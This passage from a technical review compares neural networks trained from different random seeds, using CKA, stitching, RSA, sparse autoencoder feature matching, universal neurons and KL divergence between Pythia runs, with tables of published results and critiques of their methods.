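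In *Knowledge Consistency Between Neural Networks and Beyond*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2019) also allowed nonlinear predictions. Their instability score is the share of a layer's variance that a small trained network can't reconstruct from the same layer of another run. They trained image classifiers to recognise 200 bird species, varying either the starting weights or the half of the training data that each network received.

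| Layer | Different starting weights | Different halves of the data |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet conv4 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| AlexNet conv5 | 0.116 | 0.155 |
| VGG-16 conv4-3 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| VGG-16 conv5-3 | 0.196 | 0.198 |
| ResNet-34, last convolutional layer | 0.776 | 0.275 |

Instability was higher in the later layer of both AlexNet and VGG-16. The comparison covers only two fairly late layers of each network, so it provides no evidence about the early layers. ResNet-34's score of 0.776 is hard to explain. Networks trained on separate halves of the data should differ at least as much as networks trained on all of it, but they scored only 0.275. Liang and colleagues suggest that deep networks overfit (learn accidents of the training images) when the training set is small, but that doesn't explain why the networks trained on separate halves scored lower.

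In AlexNet and VGG-16, the linear part of the reconstruction alone accounted for roughly 70% to 80% of the variance. Wang and colleagues had found almost no matches in most convolutional layers of similar networks, though on other datasets. It seems that a layer can be mostly predictable even if very few of its neurons pass a strict matching test.

Prediction error counts all differences, including those that don't matter for the task. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) propose a test of whether the differences affect performance. They split two trained networks in half and join the front of one to the back of the other with a stitching layer, a set of linear filters that translates between them. They then train only the stitching layer so that the hybrid classifies images correctly. If the hybrid performs as well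 as the original network, they consider the two representations equivalent.

Stitching is a lenient test. It ignores anything in the front half that the back half doesn't use, and the stitching layer may learn to do some of the classification itself, so a successful swap doesn't show that the two networks have the same similarity structure. Early layers should be easier to swap than later ones, because Kornblith and colleagues found that early layers learn similar representations even on different datasets, whereas later layers don't.

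### How the measure decides the verdict

A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ on the same data. Two runs each have a layer of 100 neurons. The layers share ten directions, along each of which the images have a variance of 10. Each layer also has 90 directions of its own, each with a variance of 1, and every neuron mixes all 100 directions evenly. With many test images, the scores would be as follows.

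| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 10 · 10² / (10 · 10² + 90 · 1²) | 0.92 |
| Linear prediction, share of variance explained | 10 · 10 / (10 · 10 + 90 · 1) | 0.53 |
| Canonical correlation, mean square | 10 / 100 | 0.10 |
| Subspace matching, ε below 0.69 | No neuron passes | 0 |

Subspace matching gives zero because 90/190 of each neuron's variance is private, which leaves an error of √(90/190) = 0.69 times the neuron's length. CKA is high because it squares the variances, which gives the ten large directions most of the weight. The runs appear nearly converged under CKA but appear to have little in common under canonical correlation. This situation is realistic, since Kornblith and colleagues found only about ten shared dimensions in layers of 64 neurons.

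The example also suggests why CKA was so much better than canonical correlation at finding corresponding layers across seeds in Kornblith and colleagues' test. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) confirmed that CKA can find them, using five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. On average, each layer was most similar to the same layer in the other runs.

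Layers can be matched correctly even if they aren't very similar. A layer that has a CKA of 0.6 with its counterpart and 0.5 with every other layer is still matched correctly. The result shows that runs go through similar stages in the same order, but they could still differ considerably at each stage.

High CKA in early layers may not reflect learning either. Cui and colleagues added different random noise to all the weights of two copies of a trained ResNet-18 and compared the copies' first layers. Their CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Photographs with similar pixels tend to remain similar after one layer, even if its weights are random. When Cui and colleagues removed the part of each similarity table that the pixels predict, CKA fell to 0.43 for the noisy copies and 0.72 for the original and fine-tuned networks.

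The comparison used only 20 images, so CKA's inflation in wide layers may also have contributed to the score of 0.99. Calibrating by shuffling would correct for width but not for similarity between pixels, just as it can't remove a shared response to text length.

Cui and colleagues then compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and checked whether these pairs were more similar than pairs of random networks. With the correction for pixels, CKA identified all of the trained pairs as more similar in each of the first four blocks of layers, but at most 4% of them in the remaining four. The networks differed in training data as well as starting weights, so a different seed alone may not cause such a sharp drop.

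### Distances between images

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, measured how similarity structure differs between runs. They trained ten nine-layer networks (All-CNN-C) and ten seven-layer networks (All-CNN-7) on CIFAR-10. Within each design, only the starting weights varied, and the order of the training images stayed the same. For each layer, they computed the distances between all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 test images and correlated these distances between networks.

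This is RSA, except that Mehrer and colleagues square the correlation to get the shared variance. They also tested ten AlexNet networks trained on ImageNet. Agreement was high in the first layer and fell with depth. The table shows the shared variance in later layers, with the approximate correlation for comparison with the RSA figures in earlier sections.

| Design | Layer | Shared variance | Correlation |
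|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN-C | Last | 44% | 0.67 |
| All-CNN-7 | Lowest-scoring | 71% | 0.84 |
| AlexNet | fc6, the first fully connected layer | 62% | 0.79 |
| AlexNet | Second-to-last | 84% | 0.92 |

In All-CNN-C, changing only the starting weights reduced agreement between networks about as much as training them on entirely separate photographs of the same categories. Liang and colleagues similarly found that separate training data made little difference to the instability of AlexNet's conv4 or either VGG-16 layer they tested.

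The correlation of 0.67 is only slightly higher than the 0.64 that Koepke and colleagues found between an image model and a language model given detailed captions. The two figures come from different images and very different networks, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, some of the disagreement between image and language models could be of a kind that also occurs between training runs of a single model. Image models from the same family agreed much more closely in Koepke and colleagues' study, with an RSA of about 0.95, so networks don't always diverge as much as the All-CNN-C runs did.

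The divergence also depends on the distance measure. The 44% figure comes from correlation distance, which compares the pattern of a layer's responses and ignores their overall strength. With Euclidean distance, the shared variance in the same layer was 74%. Correlation distance can also change when a representation rotates, so part of the disagreement was trivial. Subtracting each neuron's average response reduces this problem, but it increased agreement only slightly.

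To find where the runs differed, Mehrer and colleagues averaged the representations of the 100 images in each category and compared the distances between the ten averages. In the last layer of All-CNN-C, runs shared 88% of the variance in these distances, compared with 44% for distances between individual images. Distances between averages of randomly chosen groups of images were less consistent across runs than distances between category averages, so averaging alone doesn't explain the difference. Distances between images in the same category became less consistent with depth, by about as much as distances between all images. Runs therefore differ much less in how they arrange categories, such as cats and trucks, than in how they arrange the images within a category.

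### Why later layers differ more

Early layers have less freedom to differ between runs. Wang and colleagues point out that these layers receive the same images and that each of their filters has few weights, so their representations occupy a space with few dimensions. Two runs can easily cover most of that space. Later layers can combine the simple features from early layers in many ways, and small differences between runs can accumulate.

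The training objective also leaves later layers partly undetermined. A classifier has to separate cats from trucks, but the labels don't specify how to arrange the cats. Mehrer and colleagues found that the better a layer of All-CNN-C separated the categories, the less similar its representations were across runs (correlation −0.92). This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because both category separation and similarity across runs change with depth.

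Further evidence comes from dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. A dropout rate of 60% raised the shared variance between runs in the last layer of All-CNN-C from 44% to 65%. Images also clustered more tightly around their category averages, which were already consistent between runs. At 80%, these averages became less consistent (74% shared variance, compared with 88% without dropout) and overall agreement fell again.

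Agreement between runs in the last layer was highest after the first pass through the training data, then declined as accuracy rose (correlation −0.91). Some of this decline could come from the loss of superficial agreement, because early in training a network's representations may still largely reflect similarity between pixels, which all runs have in common. The result therefore doesn't show that better networks generally agree less, although it appears to be the opposite of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which better models agree more.

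Some differences between runs could be noise from overfitting. When Liang and colleagues kept only the part of a VGG-16 layer that another run could reconstruct, accuracy rose from about 43% to 45%, so the discarded part was evidently not useful in that case. However, the training set was small, so networks trained on more data might differ in useful ways.

Wang and colleagues argue that agreement should return near the output, because two accurate classifiers must have similar outputs, and the layers just before the output must then be similar too. They found no such similarity near the output of VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet, and attribute this to the networks' relatively low accuracy. The recovery in AlexNet from 62% to 84% fits their explanation. In All-CNN-C, agreement did not recover and was lowest in the last layer.

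A network's outputs restrict only part of the layer before them. The smallest network that Dong and colleagues tested has 64 neurons in its second-to-last layer and ten outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the 64 neurons, so the layer's activity can vary in at least 54 independent directions without changing any output. Two training runs could therefore give identical answers to every image and still differ freely in those directions.

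Dong and colleagues prove that the remaining directions aren't fixed either if only the network's choice of category matters. Applying an increasing function, such as cubing, to all the outputs leaves the largest one largest. A second network could produce these new outputs and make the same choices, although no linear map would relate the two networks' second-to-last layers. Actual training is more restrictive because it also rewards giving the correct category a high probability. Even when Dong and colleagues trained a pair of networks to differ in this way, a linear map still explained 51.2% of the variance.

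All of these experiments used convolutional image classifiers, and the last layers of language models may differ less between runs. A language model typically computes scores for tens of thousands of possible next words from a few thousand numbers, so its output usually depends on every direction in the last layer. If two runs gave identical probabilities for every next word, their last layers would normally be linear transformations of each other. The distances between items could still differ, and this argument doesn't apply to the middle layers.

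## Comparing the features found in different runs

Comparing whole layers can't show whether two networks respond to the same specific things, such as a comma or the name of a disease. Single neurons are hard to compare because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the original network's activations using a few features from a large dictionary.

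Autoencoders also have random seeds, so two dictionaries may differ because the models differ or only because the autoencoders do. There are therefore two separate questions, whether one model yields the same features under different autoencoder seeds and whether separately trained models share features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At a given layer it represents each token by a vector h. The autoencoder computes

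z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns h into a list of feature strengths z, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. The function σ sets most of these entries to zero. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds h by adding the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts the weights W and b so that ĥ comes close to h. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. A typical dictionary might have 16,384 features for vectors of 768 numbers, with 64 of them active on any one token.

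Autoencoder types differ mainly in how they keep z sparse. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of tokens. The older ReLU type sets negative entries to zero and penalizes the total strength of the features. JumpReLU learns a separate cut-off for each feature.

### Matching two dictionaries

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. If both dictionaries come from the same model, their vectors lie in the same space, and researchers can compare them by cosine similarity. The simplest rule matches each feature in dictionary A to the most similar one in B, but it may match several features in A to the same one in B. Mutual best match counts a pair only if each feature is the other's closest match. The Hungarian algorithm pairs all the features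 one to one to maximize total similarity.

Whatever the matching rule, a pair usually counts as a match only if its cosine similarity reaches a threshold, most often 0.7. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so they would almost never match by chance. But 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two features the same, because it allows an angle of about 46 degrees between them. At that angle, only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

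### One model, different autoencoder seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. On Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only about 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, two autoencoders with 32,768 features each shared 42%.

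With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries. This share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. A language model described one as responding to definite articles and similar words in legal text, and this description predicted well when the feature was active. The feature it was paired with in another dictionary had a similarity of 0.27 to it and responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

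Smaller dictionaries tend to agree more. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that dictionaries of 15 features matched at an average rate of 93%. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the rate was 92% with 512 features, 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768. The largest dictionary also had twice as many active features per token, which Paulo and Belrose found also lowers agreement. Rates vary between models and layers too, from about 6% to 74% in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

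Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU autoencoders agreed more across seeds than TopK ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this difference more closely in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The next table compares several types of autoencoder on the same layer.

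| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU dictionaries are the most consistent but reconstruct the activations least accurately. Greater consistency doesn't always require worse reconstruction, since JumpReLU explained as much variance as the last TopK version with a third as many unstable features.

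In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, a feature reappeared on average in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found 30%, but they used a larger dictionary and a different model, and they required the encoder vectors to match. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries are sometimes more stable. When they quadrupled the dictionary size, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia 160M.

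### Unstable features in shared subspaces

A feature that doesn't reappear in another run may still describe something that every dictionary captures. Suppose some of a model's activations vary within a plane. One autoencoder covers the plane with three features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each set can reproduce any point in the plane by adding positive amounts of its features. But the closest features from the two sets are 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the match rate at the 0.7 threshold is zero.

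Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one dictionary occupied a narrower region than its stable features, and the main directions of that region also accounted well for the unstable features of other dictionaries. A classifier trained on one dictionary to recognise unstable features by their direction did almost as well on another. The region was still broad, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable features.

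A test of whether shared subspaces could cause the instability used synthetic data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the dictionaries trained with other seeds.

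The synthetic result supports the explanation, but the autoencoders must have done more than choose different directions within the plane. If each had placed 20 features exactly in the plane, nearly every feature would have had a neighbour within 46 degrees in the other dictionaries. The learned features probably also mixed in directions from outside the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the experiment demonstrates one possible mechanism and doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

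Unstable features also affect the model's output less, at least individually. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Even so, removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to next-token prediction. Many unstable features respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

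As a control, autoencoders were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of their features were stable, but the automatic descriptions of them could score well. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a feature will reappear with another seed.

Some features may reappear because they copy individual neurons of the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a block's output from its input. Of a million features learned from one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only about 22,000 reappeared with a second seed. The layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activity are counted separately. In most settings, more than half of the features that reappeared corresponded to single neurons.

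### More training data

Seed dependence could result from training the autoencoders on too little data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used Paulo and Belrose's criterion for shared features to compare dictionaries trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million.

| Model | Type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
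|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

More data helped in every case. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well long before its individual features stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation only once. These statements are hard to reconcile, so the benefit of more data may come partly from longer training.

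The comparison also does not test different seeds. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched features, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,000 features in each dictionary, this would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same weights. Dictionaries with different starting weights would probably agree less.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on a fixed fraction of the data leads to the same features as training on all of it, once there is enough data. Two of the conditions are that training finds the best dictionary and that there is only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its features. More data can't guarantee either. In the example of the plane, unlimited data would not make one set of three directions better than the other. Gerasimov and colleagues' results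 are consistent with a limit to what more data can do. As they increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), a study of how deleting some of a model's weights changes its features, reports much lower match rates. Across three small language models and their pruned versions, TopK dictionaries with different seeds matched at rates of 1.1% to 3.9%. The threshold was 0.7, as in Paulo and Belrose's study, and the dictionaries were smaller, with about 9,000 to 18,000 features, so neither factor can explain the lower rates. The rates are probably lower because these autoencoders learned from only 1.5 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK results at 5 million tokens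 are similarly low.

The threshold can greatly change the match rate. For Qwen3-8B with BatchTopK and 50 million tokens, 18% of features matched at a threshold of 0.7, 49% at 0.5, and 73% at 0.3. A match rate is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold, the size and type of the dictionary, and the amount of training data.

### Neurons shared by separately trained models

All of these experiments changed the autoencoder and kept the model fixed, so they don't show whether separately trained models contain different features. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons, without an autoencoder, across five GPT-2 models of the same design, trained on the same data from different seeds.

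Because separately trained models have no common axes, Gurnee and colleagues compared when neurons were active, using 100 million tokens of text. As Li and colleagues had done with image classifiers, they matched each neuron in one model with its most strongly correlated counterpart in each of the other four. They then repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them. This gives an excess correlation:

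excess = average over the other models of (highest correlation with a neuron − highest correlation with a random mixture)

The subtraction accounts for high correlations that arise by chance among so many candidates. If a neuron's best correlations average 0.80 with real neurons and 0.25 with mixtures, its excess is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, but noted that no principled threshold exists.

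Only 1,253 of GPT2-medium's 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were classed as universal, compared with about 1,500 of GPT2-small's 36,864 (4.2%). The larger model therefore has a smaller share of universal neurons but a similar number of them. Size can't be the only factor, since Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT2-small and a share of only 1.3%. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the output probabilities of larger models return to agreement faster late in training, so larger models don't agree less in every respect.

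The universal neurons usually had a clear role. Some responded to a particular letter, to a preceding comma or to medical text, and one made the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. A neuron with a close counterpart in one model generally had one in all the others, so the matches are unlikely to be due to chance.

Together, the remaining 96% to 99% of neurons may still represent the same features in each model. Their activity mostly followed a bell curve, as expected if each neuron mixed several features, and two models could mix the same features differently. The low share is therefore much weaker evidence against convergence of features than against convergence of individual neurons.

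*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and more than 80% of those present at one stage were still universal at the next. Switching them off made the models' predictions significantly worse. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, so this effect is best compared with that of switching off other neurons with equally large weights.

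Models can also share an overall organisation but differ in the details. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four language models trained from different seeds by their susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data. A two-dimensional map of these responses had the same broad layout for every seed, including a fin-shaped group of spacing tokens such as spaces and line breaks. Curves for particular kinds of token had similar shapes across seeds at first, but differed more once the curves for different kinds began to separate during training. The similarity of the maps is weak evidence about individual features, because a two-dimensional map leaves out most of the detail.

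### The same-model baseline

Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to compare separately trained models, as long as they match features by when they are active. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues (2024), who found that the spaces spanned by features were similar even across different language models. But interpreting a match rate between models requires knowing the rate for two autoencoders trained on the same model. A 25% match rate between two models is close to the maximum if the same-model rate is 30%, but far from it if that rate is 90%.

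The pruning study shows that a comparison can mislead if it doesn't treat seeds in the same way. Borobia and colleagues used a method called Wanda to delete 30% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B, then matched the features of the original and pruned models. Pruning keeps the model's axes, so comparing directions is reasonable here. The match rate was 66.9%, while two dictionaries of the original model with different seeds matched at only 2.7%. Ignoring the difference in how seeds were treated would suggest that the original model has about 25 times as much in common with its pruned version as with itself.

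The large gap probably comes from the autoencoders' starting weights, though Borobia and colleagues interpret it as confirmation that they are measuring real effects of pruning. A changed model can't resemble the original more than the original resembles itself, so something other than the models must have raised the 66.9%. The study used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between conditions, which probably means that the autoencoders for the original and pruned models started from the same weights. With so little training data, many features may have stayed close to their starting values.

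A fair test would compare the original and pruned models using different autoencoder seeds, and check the resulting agreement rate against the 2.7%. If the rate were 2.4%, for example, the pruned model would have kept about 90% of the agreement possible with these autoencoders. A rate of 0.5% would mean that pruning had changed most of the reproducible features.

Shared starting weights could also explain why, surprisingly, rare features survived pruning better than common ones. When Borobia and colleagues removed the smallest 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match afterwards, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. Training changes a feature mainly when it is active, so rare features would tend to stay closest to their shared starting point.

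The same problem may affect comparisons that use published dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed explains why another group succeeded in matching features between neighbouring layers of those models.

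## Comparing the predictions of different runs

Two runs can share few individual features and still make the same predictions, so researchers also compare outputs directly. Training minimizes a language model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. The loss doesn't depend on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the other tokens, so two runs with equal loss may predict differently.

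Suppose only three words can follow "She poured the", namely "tea", "milk" and "wine". One run gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. If the next word is "tea", both runs have a loss of −log₂ 0.7, or 0.51 bits. KL divergence compares the whole lists and does detect the difference:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(w) · log₂ [ p(w) / q(w) ] = 0.7 · log₂ 1 + 0.2 · log₂ 2 + 0.1 · log₂ ½ = 0.1 bits

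Averaging the loss over many texts may not reveal the difference either. If "tea" comes next 70% of the time and the other two words 15% each, both runs have an average loss of 1.21 bits.

### Agreement between seeds

Fehlauer and colleagues measured how much a language model's predictions depend on the seed. They define convergence in a given context as the negative expected KL divergence between two runs, A and B, that differ only in seed:

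conv(context) = −E[ KL(p_A, p_B) ]

The average over many contexts is the expected convergence. It is zero if the runs make identical predictions and becomes more negative as they disagree more. "Convergence" here means the level of agreement at one point in training, so it can fall as well as rise.

Fehlauer and colleagues prefer this measure to a correlation between the runs' losses on individual tokens, which can understate or overstate how similar their predictions are. Two untrained models give every token nearly the same probability, yet their losses are almost uncorrelated because the small deviations are random. If two models predict tokens purely by frequency, their losses have a correlation near 1, even if one model is much more confident than the other.

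The models came from a collection of Pythia language models described in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which has ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each model was trained for 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each. Fehlauer and colleagues used five seeds per size, which makes ten pairs at each size, and compared their predictions for 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on.

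### Four phases of training

Agreement between seeds rose and fell in four phases.

| Phase | Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What coincides with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to about 16 | Hardly changes | All tokens have nearly equal probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Models learn how common each token is |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Models begin to use context |
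| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | Rises slowly in larger models | Induction heads form |

In the uniform phase, the steps are too small to change the predictions much. During sharp convergence, every run learns roughly the same token frequencies and ignores the context, so the runs' predictions differ little. The predictions diverge when the runs start to use context, apparently because each run uses it differently.

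The loss fell throughout training, even during the sharp-divergence phase, so the runs were getting closer to the true distribution of text while moving away from each other. The three-word example shows how this can happen. Two runs that give each word a probability of one third agree perfectly and have a loss of 1.58 bits. When they reach the probabilities given above, their average loss has dropped to 1.21 bits, but the KL divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.1. Both have learned that "tea" is most likely, but they make different errors about the other two words. The divergence can't keep rising indefinitely as the loss falls, because two runs that matched the true distribution exactly would also match each other.

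An induction head is a part of a language model that continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again. A component in an earlier layer has already recorded, in each token's representation, which token came before it. The induction head uses these records to find a token that followed "Ms", in this case "Okafor", and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. The same rule works for any pair of tokens, including names that never occurred in the training data.

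Fehlauer and colleagues looked for induction heads indirectly, by measuring how much better the models predicted a text's 500th token from the preceding 400 tokens than from the preceding 50. This advantage began to grow at about the time reconvergence started. They suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, which is plausible because copying from the text should give similar predictions in every run.

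However, the timing is the only evidence for this, and the learning rate, which determines how much each step changes the weights, peaks at about the same point. It rises during a warm-up period, which van der Wal and colleagues say ends at around step 2,000, and then declines for the rest of training. Smaller steps alone could make the runs settle. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the warm-up may distort the early phases. They also note that the three smallest models have the same learning rate but differ in agreement, so the learning rate can't explain everything.

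### Model size and kind of word

Larger models reconverged faster. In the smallest models, agreement between runs levelled off after step 2,000 and ended about where it had been before training. Fehlauer and colleagues conclude that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions.

The level of agreement between models before training is an odd baseline, because untrained models agree only in not favouring any token. Trained models make confident predictions, so they have much more room to disagree. Small models whose agreement ends at its starting level have not reached a shared solution, but they may still have learned much in common.

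The study may also understate agreement among the largest models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in loss and unusually low final accuracy. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3, which is in four of their ten pairs at that size.

Once the models began to use context, agreement between runs depended heavily on what kind of word came next. It stayed fairly high for common words but fell sharply for rare ones, ending lower than before training. Agreement was also higher for function words, such as "the", "she" or "must", than for nouns, verbs or adjectives. For nouns it ended at or below its starting level, while for verbs it was generally higher. A regression on word frequency, part of speech and model size supported these results.

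These groups depend on the word that actually came next, whereas KL divergence compares predictions for every possible next word. The result for rare words is therefore about the contexts where they occur, and the next word is probably hard to predict in many of these. Runs agreed strongly on tokens that the finished model predicted with a loss below 1 bit. Above 1 bit, agreement was similar at low and high losses, even those over 8 bits.

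Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) had already found a similar effect of frequency in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They tracked the loss on a million tokens in five training runs, and the loss varied less between runs for more frequent tokens.

### Other tasks and models

Fehlauer and colleagues repeated the comparison on BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. They divided each sentence's probability by the sum for the pair to get a distribution over two outcomes, then computed the KL divergence between runs. Agreement went through broadly the same phases.

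They also tested MultiBERT, a set of models that predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Agreement again fell sharply and then slowly recovered. But no checkpoints are available between step 0 and step 20,000, so the test provides no evidence about the first two phases or the start of the divergence.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that agreement fell during training and did not recover. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until the end of training. If the runs chose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that they gave the same answer to about 63% of the questions. Accuracy was still similar across seeds, apart from the two unstable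 runs.

The two results are compatible, because probabilities can move closer together without changing which answer is most likely. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak occurred because all the runs chose the same wrong answers at first. Kappa therefore provides no evidence that further training makes the runs' answers more similar.

The evidence for the four phases also comes from little data. The 4,662 tokens would fill only about ten pages, and dividing them by frequency or part of speech leaves some groups with few tokens. The text is primarily in English, so other languages may show a different pattern.

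### The size of the disagreement

KL divergence is easier to interpret when compared with other differences between models. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated it from the probabilities that models assigned to 10,000 texts, leaving out the two unstable Pythia runs.

| Models compared | KL divergence, bits per byte of text |
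|---|---|
| One run, 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Different seeds, 410 million parameters | About 0.1 |
| Different sizes, 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| Before and after rounding the weights to 8 bits | 0.44 (median) |
| Random pairs from all types of model | 2.2 (median) |

Changing the seed had a smaller effect than changing the model's size. The figures for fine-tuning and rounding come from other models, so they allow only a rough comparison.

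### Larger models

The best evidence on larger models comes from Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They compared runs with different seeds in several model families, using models with up to 9.7 billion parameters. They pooled the runs' predictions by averaging the log probabilities, then measured how far the pooled prediction's loss fell below the runs' average loss.

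They call this reduction the spread. It equals the average KL divergence from the pooled prediction to each run's prediction, so it is zero if the runs agree. In the three-word example, pooling gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14, and the spread is 0.025 bits. A correction for the small number of runs doubles this to 0.05 bits, which is half the KL divergence between the two runs.

The next table shows the corrected spread for the smallest and largest models in each family, in bits per byte and as a share of the reducible loss (the part of the loss that a perfect model would avoid). DataDecide appears twice because its models learned from two collections of text.

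| Family | Parameters | Spread | Share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 405 million | 0.068 to 0.043 | 8.1% to 11.7% |
| DataDecide, C4 text | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 0.055 to 0.030 | 5.3% to 11.8% |
| DataDecide, Dolma text | 190 million to 1.3 billion | 0.039 to 0.029 | 9.5% to 11.6% |
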